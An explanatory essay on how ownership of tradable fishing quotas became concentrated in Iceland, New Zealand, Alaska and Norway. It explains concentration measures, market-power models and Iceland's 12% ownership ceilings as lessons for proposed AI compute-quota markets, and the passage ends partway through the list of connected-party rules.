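# Consolidation under tradable fishing quotas and what it warns about markets in AI compute rights

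## What is a tradable fishing quota, and how is its concentration measured?

A tradable fishing quota is a sellable right to catch a set share of a government's seasonal catch limit for one fish stock. It is usually called an individual transferable quota (ITQ). Iceland's herring boats could trade their quotas from 1979, and nearly the whole Icelandic fleet used ITQs from 1991. New Zealand introduced them for 26 species in 1986. The United States adopted a version for halibut and sablefish off Alaska in 1992 and called it an individual fishing quota (IFQ). In each country, quota ownership became more concentrated over time, and governments set limits to slow the consolidation. This record now interests people outside fishing because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would cap AI computing power and let states or firms trade the right to use it.

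### Too many boats

In an open fishery, other boats can catch any fish that a skipper leaves in the water. So everyone fishes harder, and owners spend more on boats than the catch can pay for. In *Overfishing*, Gissurarson (2000) gives a hypothetical example in which sixteen boats catch less than eight easily could.

Iceland first tried to control fishing by limiting time at sea. From 1977 the government cut the number of days on which boats could fish for cod and other bottom-dwelling species, but it didn't limit each boat's catch. Owners raced to land as much as possible in the days allowed, whatever the cost, in what Gissurarson calls a "Derby". New boats kept joining the fleet, and the allowance for deep-sea trawlers fell from 323 days in 1977 to 215 in 1981. In 1983 the fleet still caught 100,000 tonnes more cod than the state's Marine Research Institute had advised. Between 1945 and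 1983 the capital invested in Icelandic fishing grew by well over 1,200%, while the real value of the catch grew by 300%. Gissurarson, a politics professor, had publicly argued for private property rights in fish since 1980, so his judgments of the quota system call for more caution than his catch figures.

New Zealand's inshore fisheries had similar trouble. Connor's *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights in New Zealand* gives the strain of rapidly expanding inshore fishing as one of two motives for the 1986 reform. *A new system*, in the country's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, quotes a fisherman who thought the old complaint about too many boats and too few fish had become "too many boats chasing no fish".

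A catch quota removes the reason to hurry. An owner with the right to 250 tonnes can catch them when the weather and the price are good, and an owner who wants to leave can sell the quota. According to Gissurarson, Iceland gave the owners of sixteen boats enough quota for eight and left half of them to buy out the rest. The system was therefore designed to allow some consolidation, meaning the movement of quota to fewer owners over time.

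### One season under quota

Each season begins with the total allowable catch (TAC), the most fish of one stock that boats may take that season. In Iceland the fisheries minister sets it on the advice of the Marine Research Institute, and from 1995 a rule tied the figure for cod to 25% of the fishable stock. Holders own quota share, a lasting right to a percentage of each year's TAC. The tonnage that a share yields in one year is its annual entitlement:

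annual entitlement = quota share × total allowable catch

Gissurarson works this through for a trawler with 0.1% of Iceland's cod. The TAC for 1999–2000 was 250,000 tonnes, so the owner could catch 250 tonnes. For the next season the government set the TAC at 220,000 tonnes, and the same 0.1% came to 220. (The sum is a little too neat, since in 1999–2000 the government kept back almost 35,000 tonnes of cod for small boats and some 6,500 for other purposes.)

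The owner can send the trawler out to catch the 250 tonnes, sell some or all of this year's tonnage to another boat while keeping the share, or sell the 0.1% share, along with the claim on every later year. Selling only the year's tonnage amounts to renting out the share for a season.

Fishers need entitlement to cover the fish they catch. Iceland requires boats to weigh every landing on approved scales in port, and its Fisheries Directorate publishes each vessel's running balance online. In New Zealand, a fisher who lands fish without entitlement pays a fee called a deemed value, and for many stocks the rate rises with the size of the overrun.

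Countries differ in how freely owners can transfer their annual entitlement. According to Fisheries New Zealand's *About annual catch entitlement (ACE)*, New Zealand divides every stock into 100 million shares and gives each owner an amount of ACE, as the annual entitlement is called there, at the start of the fishing year. If the commercial limit for a stock were 2,000 tonnes, one share would yield 20 grams of fish. Owners may sell their ACE at any time in the year. Alaska's rules on leasing are much stricter. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*, holders get a permit each year and may fish it at any point in a season of more than eight months, but they may lease it only under very limited provisions. Iceland's rules fall between the two. Since 1998, the amount a vessel transfers away in a year, minus the amount it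 receives, may not exceed half of its entitlement.

### Who gets the first shares

Governments have mostly given the first shares free to people and firms that were already fishing, in proportion to their past catch. These are called the initial recipients. Iceland divided the quota for cod and other bottom fish according to each vessel's catch between November 1981 and October 1983, with corrections for boats that had been under repair or had started late. It had earlier split the herring quota equally, which was easy because the herring boats were similar in size. In Alaska the first shares went to people who had owned or leased vessels with halibut or sablefish landings in 1988–1990. Gissurarson doubts that Icelandic owners would have agreed to any other method, since an auction would have made their boats and skills almost worthless overnight.

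*Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*, a chapter on the history of New Zealand's quota system, gives the fullest account of whom such a rule left out there. Inshore owners could base their claim on the best of three fishing seasons, 1981/82 to 1983/84. Only vessel owners qualified, so the skippers and crews who had helped build up that catch history got nothing. A new legal definition of a commercial fisher had already excluded part-time fishers, many of them Māori in rural areas, and the government paid them no compensation.

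Fishers also had a reason to inflate their catch records, because the ministry announced in 1983 that past catch would count toward quota. To weaken that incentive, it did not reveal which seasons would count until May 1985. According to Te Ara, fishers still increased their activity once they knew quotas were coming. For 21 species, the claims added up to more fish than the ministry meant to allow. It bought back 15,700 tonnes for NZ$42.4 million and then removed the remaining excess through proportional cuts. Appeal judges heard more than 2,000 cases, and about a thousand ended with the owner getting more quota.

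After that a newcomer had to buy what an established owner had received for nothing.

### The lasting share and the annual entitlement

A quota share and the yearly tonnage it entitles someone to catch can belong to different people. Ngāi Tahu Seafood, the fishing company of a Māori tribe that received quota in settlement of treaty claims, supports about 55 independent fishers and fishing companies with the quota it owns. Such a fisher may have a boat, a crew and decades of experience and still need to find catch entitlement every year. A legal limit on owning quota does not address this dependence unless it also covers the yearly entitlement, and New Zealand's limits do not.

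New Zealand took fifteen years to fully separate the long-term right to a share of the catch from the right to catch a given year's tonnage. In 1986 a quota was a right to a fixed number of tonnes, so the government could cut the catch only by buying quota back. When orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, seemed close to collapse, a buyback looked too expensive, and in 1990 Parliament turned the tonnages into percentages of the total allowed catch. This moved the risk of a bad year for the stock from the taxpayer to the quota holder. Until 2001, an owner who rented out quota was still legally leasing the long-term right for a short period. The annual catch entitlement (ACE) then made the year's tonnage a separate legal right. Iceland's Supreme Court had made the same distinction for tax purposes in 1993, when it treated the sale of a share as a sale of property and the sale of one season's entitlement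 as ordinary income.

A compute quota would apply this arrangement to AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, counted in chips or in operations. An authority would cap the total, allocate shares of it to states or firms, and let them use, sell or perhaps rent out what their shares yield. Compute quotas are so far only a proposal. Their designers have good reason to study fisheries, where regulators have already set caps, allocated shares and allowed trade, and have decades of records of who ended up with the shares. Those regulators have also had to answer questions that a compute authority would face, such as whether past use should earn a larger initial share and whether ownership limits should cover rented rights.

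### Measuring concentration

Quota can change owners without becoming more concentrated. Concentration is the share of the total that the largest holders have at one moment. By February 2000, the first recipients held only 19% of the quota that Iceland had originally allocated for bottom fish, but that figure alone does not show concentration. If every seller had sold to a different newcomer, the holdings would have stayed as spread out as before.

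The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest four, ten or twenty holders. In a June 2023 conference paper, *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle calculated all three ratios for 18 inshore species in the 2017–18 season. For trevally, the most concentrated of the finfish, the top four owners had 73% of the quota, the top ten 87% and the top twenty 94%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how quota is divided among the top holders. The top-four share is 100% whether four holders have 25% each or one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

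The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up that difference. It is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first holder's share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on through all n holders. Ten holders with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and four with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. One holder with 97% and three with 1% each score 9,412, and a single holder with 100% scores 10,000. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so four holders with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 score 2,600, slightly more than the 2,500 for four equal holders. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal holders that would produce it. Trevally's quota score of 1,388 is equivalent to about seven equal owners.

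The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the quota is divided among its holders. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the quota held by the smallest 20%, 40%, 80% and so on of holders. The curve is a straight diagonal when holdings are equal and sags below it when they are unequal. The Gini is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, so 0 means that everyone holds the same amount and a figure near 1 means that one holder has almost everything. In Stewart and colleagues' data, with all 18 species combined by value, the smallest 80% of owners have 15% of the quota and the largest 2% have 55%. Joining their published points with straight lines gives a Gini of roughly 0.81 for ownership and 0.59 for actual catch. The Gini does not depend on how many holders are left, so two firms with half the quota each have a Gini of 0, even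 though their HHI is 5,000.

Most studies judge an HHI by the bands that US competition authorities use for mergers, which have changed over time. Under the 2010 guidelines from the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, a market was moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500 and highly concentrated above that. In 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* records, the two agencies returned to the thresholds they first set in 1982, under which a market is moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. These bands are still in use. The law firm Axinn reported in *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* that the commission's next chairman had kept them, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide updated in July, describes them as still shaping merger review.

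| Equal holders | HHI | 2010 bands | Current bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 833 | unconcentrated | unconcentrated |
| 8 | 1,250 | unconcentrated | moderate |
| 6 | 1,667 | moderate | moderate |
| 5 | 2,000 | moderate | high |
| 4 | 2,500 | moderate (upper limit) | high |
| 3 | 3,333 | high | high |

Stewart and colleagues used the 2010 bands and classed quota ownership as unconcentrated in all 18 species. Ten of the 18 scored between 1,000 and 1,400, so they would count as moderately concentrated under the current bands, even with the same owners. Neither set of bands fits quota exactly, because the agencies wrote them for mergers between firms that sell the same product. A company with a third of the quota for one stock may have no influence on the world price of fish but still decide who in the local harbour gets to fish.

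The score also depends on who counts as one holder. Stewart and colleagues treated companies with a director in common as a single owner. Combining two holders with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, so counting two of the ten equal holders above as one would raise the score from 1,000 to 1,200. The score also depends on whether shares are calculated for a single stock or a whole species. New Zealand manages 98 species or species groups as 642 separate stocks, and entitlement for one area cannot be used in another. One company could hold every share of a local stock while the score for the species as a whole stayed low.

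## Why does tradable quota gather in fewer hands?

An owner may buy quota because their boat can catch the fish more cheaply than the seller's, or because they want influence over the price of quota or over competitors who need it. Both motives can produce the same HHI, but cheaper fishing increases the fishery's total earnings, while influence over prices moves money to the large holder and usually wastes some of it.

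### The cost of a boat

Suppose a fish stock has an annual catch limit of 1,000 tonnes, and ten owners each hold quota for 100 tonnes. Every tonne sells for $5,000 more than the fuel, bait and wages it takes to catch it. Each owner has one boat, which could catch 250 tonnes and costs $300,000 a year in insurance, mooring and upkeep however much it catches. An owner earns $500,000 from the fish, pays $300,000 in boat costs and keeps $200,000. Together the ten owners keep $2 million.

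Four boats could catch the same fish. The catch would still bring in $5.0 million, but the boats would cost $1.2 million instead of $3.0 million, leaving a profit of $3.8 million.

An owner who stops fishing gives up $200,000 a year, or $2,000 a tonne. A neighbour whose boat has room earns an extra $5,000 on each tonne, because the boat costs the same either way. Any price between $2,000 and $5,000 a tonne per year leaves both better off. At $3,500, the seller of 100 tonnes gets $350,000 instead of $200,000, and the buyer earns an extra $150,000 after paying for the quota. Trading continues until only four full boats remain. By then the HHI has risen from 1,000 to 2,500, although no owner had any power over prices.

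The gain exists only if the seller stops paying the $300,000. An owner who still owes the bank for a boat that nobody wants saves less by leaving and will hold out for a higher price. If none of the cost went away, the seller would need the full $5,000 a tonne, and there would be no gain to share with the buyer. An owner who sells 50 tonnes and keeps fishing the other 50 gives up the full margin on the tonnes sold and saves none of the $300,000, so the trades that cut costs tend to be those in which the owner sells everything and stops fishing.

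The example explains why there are fewer boats, but not quite why there are fewer owners. All ten owners could keep their quota shares, and six of them could rent their annual entitlement to the four who still fish, at the same $2,000 to $5,000 a tonne. Where the law allows renting freely, as in New Zealand, a fleet can shrink without any change in who owns the shares. Alaska mostly forbids renting, so an owner there who wants to retire a boat has to sell the shares. If ownership concentrates even where renting is easy, something besides the cost of boats is contributing.

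### Holding quota to move its price

The saving on boats doesn't depend on who gets the quota first. If the government gave all 1,000 tonnes to one owner with one boat, that owner would still gain by selling 750 tonnes to three others. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* describes the general form of this result, the "independence property", in which the final holdings in a permit market do not depend on the initial ones under certain conditions.

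One of those conditions is that every trader takes the market price as given. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1984) models a market in which one trader does not. An earlier version of the model is in Hahn's doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981). The model is about pollution permits, but the argument also applies to fishing quota. One large firm trades with many small ones. Each small firm buys or sells until one more permit is worth the market price to it. The large firm knows that its purchases push the price up and its sales push it down, and it picks the price that suits it best.

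In a fishing version, one large company and a group of small owners share the 1,000 tonnes. This time each extra tonne is worth less than the one before, because boats have to go further for it. The first tonne is worth about $5,000 to the company and the value falls by $5 with each further tonne, so the 500th is worth $2,500. The same values apply to the small owners as a group. The fishery earns most when each side catches 500 tonnes. Competition would lead to that split, at a price of $2,500 a tonne, whatever the initial allotment.

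| Company's initial allotment | Its trade under competition | Its trade when it uses its influence | Resulting quota price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | buys 300 | buys 200 | $2,000 |
| 500 tonnes | none | none | $2,500 |
| 800 tonnes | sells 300 | sells 200 | $3,000 |

If the company starts with 800 tonnes, it gains $75,000 by selling 200 tonnes instead of 300, because it gets a higher price for each. The small owners lose $125,000, so the fishery as a whole earns $50,000 less than the $3.75 million it could have earned. The losses are the same when the company starts with 200 tonnes and buys too little.

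The company's best choice follows a rule:

v − P = (q − q₀) / s

Here v is the value to the company of one more tonne, P is the quota price, q is the tonnage the company keeps to fish, and q₀ is its initial allotment. The last term, s, is how many tonnes the small owners cut from their demand when the price rises by a dollar (0.2 in the example). The fishery earns most when v equals P, which happens only if q equals q₀, meaning the company started with exactly what it would use under competition. Hahn proved that the loss grows as the initial allotment moves away from that amount in either direction.

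So size alone does not give a company power over the quota price. A company that holds 60% of the quota and catches 60% of the fish doesn't need to buy or sell quota, so it has no reason to influence the price. Holding back from trading is profitable when the company has a lot to buy or sell and the other owners respond weakly to price, so that a change of a few tonnes moves the price a lot.

In Hahn's model, market power keeps final quota holdings closer to the initial ones. A powerful buyer buys less quota than a competitive one would, so a company that starts small grows more slowly. A company with a large free allotment sells too little, so a generous first grant to a big firm can keep quota concentrated even where smaller owners would make better use of it.

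Hahn's model covers a single period. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) surveys later work on permits that holders can save for future years. A large seller can still keep the price of these permits up, but a large buyer has great difficulty holding it down, because other holders expect it to rise later and keep their permits. Quota shares last in much the same way, so a powerful seller is the more realistic worry. Even then the damage may be modest, since *ITQs, Market Power, and Efficiency Loss* (Helgesen, 2022) modelled a quota system inspired by Norway's cod fishery and found that the loss from market power was generally small.

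### Buying quota to shut out rivals

A company may also want quota because its competitors need it. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, extended Hahn's model to a large firm that sells the same product as the small ones. As Montero explains it, the firm can raise its rivals' costs by buying more permits than it otherwise would, or by selling fewer. The rivals then produce less, the price of the product rises, and the firm earns more on everything it sells. This motive leads a buyer to buy more permits, rather than fewer as in Hahn's model. Depending on the initial allotment, it can add to the waste in Hahn's model or offset some of it.

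This strategy is harder to use in fishing, because quota limits the catch itself. If a company buys a rival's 100 tonnes and catches them, the same 1,000 tonnes reach the market and the price of fish shouldn't change. To raise the price, the company has to leave quota unused. Suppose a company in the ten-boat example already fishes 400 tonnes, buys 100 more at $2,000 a tonne and doesn't use them. That costs $200,000 a year, so the price of fish must rise by more than $500 a tonne for the company to profit. If the seller demanded $5,000 a tonne, the price would have to rise by more than $1,250. A 10% cut in the catch of one stock could do that only if customers had few other fish to choose from. A rule that takes quota away from owners who don't use it would also block the strategy.

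The surf clam and ocean quahog fishery off the eastern United States is a good place to look for monopoly power, since the number of operators fell drastically after tradable quotas came in. Adelaja, Menzo and McCay (1998), in *Market Power, Industrial Organization and Tradeable Quotas*, tested for it in the markets for both kinds of clam and found none.

Trading records might not reveal exclusion. Montero gives an example in which a large firm and its rivals start with equal permit allotments, and the large firm can influence the prices of both permits and the product. Both prices end up above the competitive level, but no permits change hands, just as under competition. The firm's incentive to keep permits from its rivals is offset by its own lower output, which reduces the number of permits it needs. The offset is exact partly because of the numbers Montero chose, but the example shows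 that an ordinary pattern of trade can't rule out exclusion.

### Advantages that come with size

Large holders have advantages besides cheaper fishing and the power to move prices, including easier access to credit. If a tonne of entitlement is worth $2,000 to $5,000 a year, a buyer who wants a 10% return would pay $20,000 to $50,000 to own it permanently. A newcomer would then need $2 million to $5 million for 100 tonnes, before buying a boat. According to *Big Business Take Over of US Fisheries* (1995), a campaign paper, quota sometimes serves as collateral for loans, and people with greater assets are better placed to buy it. An initial recipient can borrow against quota they got for free to buy more, while a skipper without quota has much less to offer a bank, so the recipient can win the sale even if the skipper is the better fisher.

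Rules can have a similar effect. Suppose that reporting, monitoring equipment and legal advice cost each company $50,000 a year, whatever its size. That comes to $500 a tonne for an owner with 100 tonnes of quota and $50 a tonne for one with 1,000. Because the cost is per company rather than per boat, it favours fewer companies even after every boat is full.

Quota markets often have few deals and little public information. Nøstbakken and Wold (2025), in *The Efficiency Costs of Transfer and Consolidation Constraints*, note that most fisheries with tradable catch rights have no public quota prices. In the Norwegian cod fishery they studied, most deals bundled the quota with a boat, so even a recorded sale did not give a price per tonne. A company that buys every year learns what quota is worth, while an owner who sells once, at retirement, may have to guess. Private deals also weaken the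 restraint on buying in Hahn's model, which assumes one price for everyone. A buyer who can bargain with each seller separately can buy more without raising the price of earlier purchases, and so has less reason to hold back.

Fish processors may have a reason to outbid fishers. If a factory earns $600 on each tonne it handles and would otherwise run short of fish, its owner can pay up to $5,600 for a tonne of entitlement that is worth $5,000 to a fisher with room on the boat. Part of the extra $600 may be a real saving, since a steady supply keeps a factory busy. But the purchase also takes fish away from competing factories and leaves independent skippers with one fewer source of entitlement.

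### What trading did in Norway

Norway let the owners of some cod boats combine quotas three years before others, so researchers can separate the effect of trading from everything else that was shrinking the fleet. Its coastal boats had held individual quotas since around 1990, after the cod stock collapsed, but anyone who bought a boat with quota had to keep that boat in service. From 2004, owners of boats of 15 metres or more could move quota from one boat to another if they scrapped the emptied one. Owners of boats of 11 to 14.99 metres got the same right in 2007. A fifth of the transferred quota went to the rest of the boat's length group, and until 2016 owners could not move quota between counties.

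*Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries* (Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold, 2024) uses the three-year gap in a difference-in-differences design. It compares how likely boats of 15 to 20.99 metres and boats of 11 to 14.99 metres were to have left the register, before and after 2004. If the share of departed boats had risen by 20 percentage points in the larger class and 15 in the smaller, for instance, the method would attribute 5 points to trading and the other 15 to a decline that would have happened anyway. This is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both classes without the reform. The difference between the classes in 2001 and 2002 was not significantly different from that in 2003, which supports the assumption.

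From 2004 to 2006, when only the larger boats could trade, the reform raised the chance of exit by an average of 5 percentage points. This estimate adjusts for boats' age, length and cod landings and for how many boats their owners had; without those adjustments it is 11 points. The adjusted effect grew from 3.5 points in 2004 to 7.2 in 2006. Extending the period to 2017 raised the adjusted average to 11 points, but both groups could trade from 2007, so Abe and colleagues don't attribute all of it to the 2004 reform. The 5-point estimate may be too low, because from 2003 the state also paid to scrap boats under 15 metres, which probably drove some of the comparison boats out too.

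Concentration also rose, though the study's evidence on this is purely descriptive. Among boats, both the HHI and the Gini coefficient rose in every length group above 11 metres after that group was allowed to combine quotas. In the group below 11 metres, which never got that right, the Gini stayed fairly stable, especially after the scrapping payments ended in 2009. The number of owners fell from 2,483 in 2003 to 1,377 in 2017, and the HHI among them rose slowly. Abe and colleagues split that index into one part for the number of owners and another for how unequally they hold quota. The inequality part was larger from 2004 onward and grew faster, so the growth of some owners' holdings explains more of the rise than the fall in the number of owners does.

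The HHI was still tiny. If 1,377 owners held equal amounts, it would be about 7 on a scale that runs to 10,000. The real figure was higher, but Abe and colleagues judged concentration too low to create monopoly power. That is convincing for the sale of fish, since Norwegian cod competes in a world market, but less so for quota. A buyer could get quota only from boats in the same length group and, for most of the period, the same county, and a handful of owners might dominate a market that small.

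*Why Is Trading So Important in Cap and Trade?* (Ho, 2023) compared boats in the same fishery that could trade quota with boats under 11 metres that could not. Trading raised the catch per boat by 50–86% and productivity by 25–46%, while the price of fish did not change. That looks much more like cheaper fishing than exclusion, though the smallest boats are an imperfect comparison group because some received scrapping payments. Scale alone saved only about 1.3–5.5% of a boat's production costs, far less than in the ten-boat example. More of the gain came from productivity, as the least productive boats left and the remaining ones improved.

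Quota prices also suggest that consolidation brings real savings. Nøstbakken and Wold examined 2,260 sales between 2009 and 2017 and estimated that a kilo of cod quota was worth between about 25 and 140 Norwegian kroner, depending on the boat's length group. Quota was worth the most in the groups where the rules restricted consolidation least. Buyers evidently valued the chance to put more fish on one boat, even if some of the difference reflects the kinds of boat in each group.

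Boat costs don't explain all of the consolidation. After 2013 the number of owners with two or three boats grew considerably, and these owners kept the extra boats fishing, so they can't have been buying to save the cost of a boat. Abe and colleagues suggest that the biggest savings from combining quotas were gone by then, while combining still meant giving up a fifth of the quota and accepting an expiry date on the rest. Owners with several boats also bought more quota for each boat they kept. They may have been better at fishing or at borrowing, but the register data can't show which.

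A simple before-and-after count would have shown even less. The number of Norwegians whose main occupation was fishing fell 60% between 1940 and 1970, from 80,400 to 31,900, though Norway had no tradable cod quotas in those years. Attributing every departure after 2004 to quota trading would have blamed it for part of a decline that began decades earlier. The Gini coefficient would not help, since it excludes owners who have left.

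Iceland and New Zealand offer fewer chances for a comparison like the Norwegian one because they applied tradable quotas so widely that few similar boats remained outside them. A fall in the number of owners there reflects trading as well as better boats, changing fish stocks and young people finding other work.

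## What happened in Iceland, and why did a 12% ceiling not settle the matter?

Iceland moved to tradable quotas in steps. It set a total allowable catch for herring in 1975 and for capelin, a small schooling fish, in 1980. In 1984 it stopped relying on limits to fishing days and gave each vessel a quota for the main species. *Mapping the geographical consolidation of fishing activities in Iceland* (Edvardsson, Păstrăv and Benediktsson 2018) reports that catches fell but the fleet's capacity did not, partly because small boats stayed outside the system and many fishers switched to them to escape the limits. In 1991 a redesign brought the small boats in and made quotas fully transferable. Over ten years under the new system, the fleet lost 900 vessels, or 35%, but its total tonnage hardly changed, so the remaining boats were larger on average. Parliament added ceilings on quota ownership in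 1998.

### Ten companies with more than half

In 1991 the ten largest companies held 24% of Iceland's quota. By January 2020 the ten largest held 52%, according to *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry* (Viðarsson and Þórðarson, 2020), a study by the research company Matís for British fish buyers. In Matís' latest update of the study, written thirty-five years after the 1991 reform, the ten largest hold 57.7% and the twenty largest hold 76.8%. These percentages are in cod-equivalents, which weight each species' tonnage by its price relative to cod.

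Viðarsson and Þórðarson attribute much of the growth to the cost of equipment, since only large companies could afford the newest vessels and factories. In the early days of the system, a processing plant typically produced 12–15 kg of finished fish per person-hour, and the most advanced plants now produce more than 250 kg. One vessel typically catches as much as two to four used to. Smaller companies that depended on fewer kinds of fish struggled, and bigger ones bought them. Since 1991, employment has fallen by about 60% in processing and 35% at sea. Automation would have removed many of those jobs regardless of who owned the quota.

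On the HHI, Icelandic quota still looks dispersed. Viðarsson and Þórðarson list the fifty largest holders for 2019–20, who had 90% of the quota between them. Their shares give a score of about 380, the same as 26 equal holders. That score treats every company as independent, though, and many of them are not. Viðarsson and Þórðarson identified four clusters of companies with shared owners or long-standing cooperation:

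| Cluster | Share of all quota, 2019–20 |
|---|---|
| Samherji, Síldarvinnslan and linked companies | 17.39% |
| Brim and linked companies | 16.34% |
| FISK Seafood, Vinnslustöðin and linked companies | 10.25% |
| Vísir, Þorbjörn and linked companies | 8.13% |

Counting each cluster as one owner raises the score to about 830, which is what twelve equal holders would have. That is an upper estimate, because companies with minority stakes in each other may still make many decisions separately.

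A national total also doesn't show what happened in each species. Byrne's *Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (2021) includes a 2020 paper, written with Agnarsson, Davíðsdóttir and Oostdijk, that measured concentration in eight species between 1991 and 2017, by company and by vessel. Iceland attaches quota to vessels, so a company with six boats appears six times in the vessel index but only once in the company index, which tracks how many owners make the decisions. In several species concentration reached levels that economists associate with market power, and the legal ceilings increasingly restricted further consolidation. Byrne and the co-authors thought a review of the ceilings might be overdue. Their results could support stricter ceilings, because some species are already highly concentrated, or looser ones, if the present ceilings are preventing companies from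 cutting costs.

Published percentages for a single company can differ considerably even when no quota has been traded. The Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023) gives lasting shares across all species. Stefansson (2025), in *Four Hundred Thousand Million*, gives the tonnage that companies received at the start of the 2025–26 fishing year, before the government had set quotas for herring, capelin and mackerel.

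| Company | Allocated on 1 September 2019 | 2019–20, with species allocated later | Lasting shares, January 2023 | Allocated at the start of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brim | 9.43% | 10.47% | 11.34% | 9.16% |
| Samherji | 6.59% | 6.51% | 7.27% | 8.58% |
| Síldarvinnslan | 3.33% | 5.32% | 6.87% | not in the top five |

Síldarvinnslan holds much of its quota in species that the government allocates later, so its share looks small each September. Brim's shares of 11.34% and 9.16% were also calculated on different bases, so the apparent fall doesn't mean that the company sold quota.

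### Small boats and small towns

Iceland has a separate quota system for boats under 15 metres that fish with hooks. Owners can sell this quota only to other boats within the size limit, which keeps it away from trawlers but hasn't kept it spread among small owners. Oostdijk (2021), in *Fisheries Management under Individual Transferable Quota*, mapped the market for lasting quota shares as a network of buyers and sellers in three fishing years between 2004 and 2013, and found rapid consolidation in the small-boat fleet. Oostdijk suggests that this may have hurt fishing communities, but the analysis measures trade in quota, not the effects on towns.

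In 2006 parliament gave the small-boat system its own ceilings, including a limit on each holder of 5% of the system's total quota value. In January 2023 the three largest holders, Grunnur (4.7%), Jakob Valgeir (4.12%) and Stakkavík (4.06%), were all close to that limit. Yet Grunnur had only 0.49% of the country's whole quota in 2019–20. A company can be among the largest in its own part of the fishery and still be far below a national ceiling.

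Quota also moved between towns. Edvardsson and colleagues studied this using landings records for 83 harbours from 1982 to 2014, and calculated a Gini coefficient across harbours rather than owners. They included every harbour that landed fish in at least one of those years, so a harbour that stopped receiving fish should stay in the data as a zero. Landings of both bottom fish and pelagic fish, which live in open water, became concentrated in fewer harbours.

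Some harbours lost most of their quota when the owners sold it to another community, and earlier studies that Edvardsson and colleagues cite found the consequences devastating. Landings can also move without a sale. A large trawler needs a harbour where a factory can take its whole catch at once, so a company may stop landing fish in a small town while its quota stays the same.

In August 2026 a reporter from the Norwegian news agency NTB visited the village of Þorlákshöfn, where Jónas Henningsson and a brother run the last boat of its kind. Large companies have bought the others. Henningsson said they get offers for the boat every day but make good money and won't sell, as tu.no's *Islandsk professor* reported.

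Iceland's Fisheries Management Act (Althingi, *Lög um stjórn fiskveiða*, 2006) gives towns some protection. As the act stood in September 2023, when an owner wanted to sell a fishing vessel to a company based elsewhere, the municipality had four weeks to exercise a right of first refusal. That right covers the vessel, but the act lets the owner sell the vessel's quota share separately. The government also holds back 5.3% of each species' allowable catch for purposes that include supporting fishing communities. A boat that receives some of the tonnage set aside for struggling communities must normally land twice that amount there for processing.

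### The ceilings of 1998

Parliament introduced the ceilings in Act 27/1998. According to *Umsögn Samkeppniseftirlitsins* (2025), an opinion by Iceland's Competition Authority (Samkeppniseftirlitið), the official explanation was that ordinary competition law would not limit the concentration of quota until it was far higher than lawmakers thought acceptable.

Lawmakers' concerns went beyond fish prices. A few owners might become too powerful in their dealings with the government, other businesses and workers. These owners could also decide who entered the industry, because a new vessel could start fishing only if a comparable one left, so a newcomer had to buy out an existing operator. Lawmakers expected heavy concentration to move quota between communities and push out smaller operators. They also saw a risk to the nation, which owns the fish, if one company used a large share of the catch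 badly.

The act sets a ceiling for each main species and another for all species together. A ceiling that every owner obeys limits how few owners there can be and how high the HHI can go. With a 12% ceiling, the most concentrated outcome is eight owners with 12% each and a ninth with the remaining 4%, which gives an HHI of 8 × 12² + 4² = 1,168.

| Quota | Ceiling for one owner | Fewest possible owners | Highest possible HHI |
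|---|---|---|---|
| All species, by value | 12% | 9 | 1,168 |
| Cod | 12% | 9 | 1,168 |
| Haddock, saithe, Greenland halibut, herring, capelin, offshore shrimp | 20% | 5 | 2,000 |
| Redfish | 35% | 3 | 3,350 |

Cod quota cannot become highly concentrated by the standards of merger control unless owners get round the ceiling. Redfish quota can, and under current American thresholds so can quota for the species with a 20% ceiling. Lawmakers in 1998 therefore protected cod, the most valuable species, much more strongly than the rest.

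The ceilings left the ten largest companies room to grow. Those companies average less than 6% of the quota each, and ten companies at 12% each would hold more than all of it. According to research that Edvardsson and colleagues cite, the 25 largest raised their combined share from 39% in 2001 to 74% in 2014, and they could do so legally. If lawmakers had wanted many owners, they would have needed a much lower limit.

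A company can exceed the ceiling on total value without buying any quota, because the act calculates that value from each year's prices and tonnages. Suppose that the whole fishery consists of cod worth 80 and capelin worth 20, and that a company has 10% of the cod and 20% of the capelin. Its quota is worth 8 + 4 = 12, exactly 12% of the total. If the government allocates no capelin the next year, as happened in 2019, the company's share falls to 8 out of 80, or 10%. If the capelin quota doubles in value instead, the company's share rises to 16 out of 120, or 13.3%, which is over the ceiling.

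An owner who exceeds a ceiling has six months from the Directorate's notice to get back under it. After that, the excess lapses and goes to other vessels in proportion to their shares. The ceilings do affect how companies act. When the fishing companies Ísfélag and Rammi merged in 2023, their combined capelin quota exceeded the limit, and they promised to reduce it (Samkeppniseftirlitið, 2023). Brim held 11.34% in January 2023, less than one percentage point below the 12% ceiling.

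### When one company's quota counts as another's

A ceiling needs an attribution rule to decide when quota in one company's name counts towards another company's limit. Otherwise an owner could split 30% among three subsidiaries. The Icelandic act adds up the holdings of "connected parties", and it recognises three kinds of connection:

1. One party owns most of the shares or votes in the other, directly or indirectly.
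2. One party has actual control of the other in some other way.
3. The same people or companies own a majority of both, and each of them has at least 10%. A person's shares include those of a spouse and of relatives in the direct line, such as parents and children.

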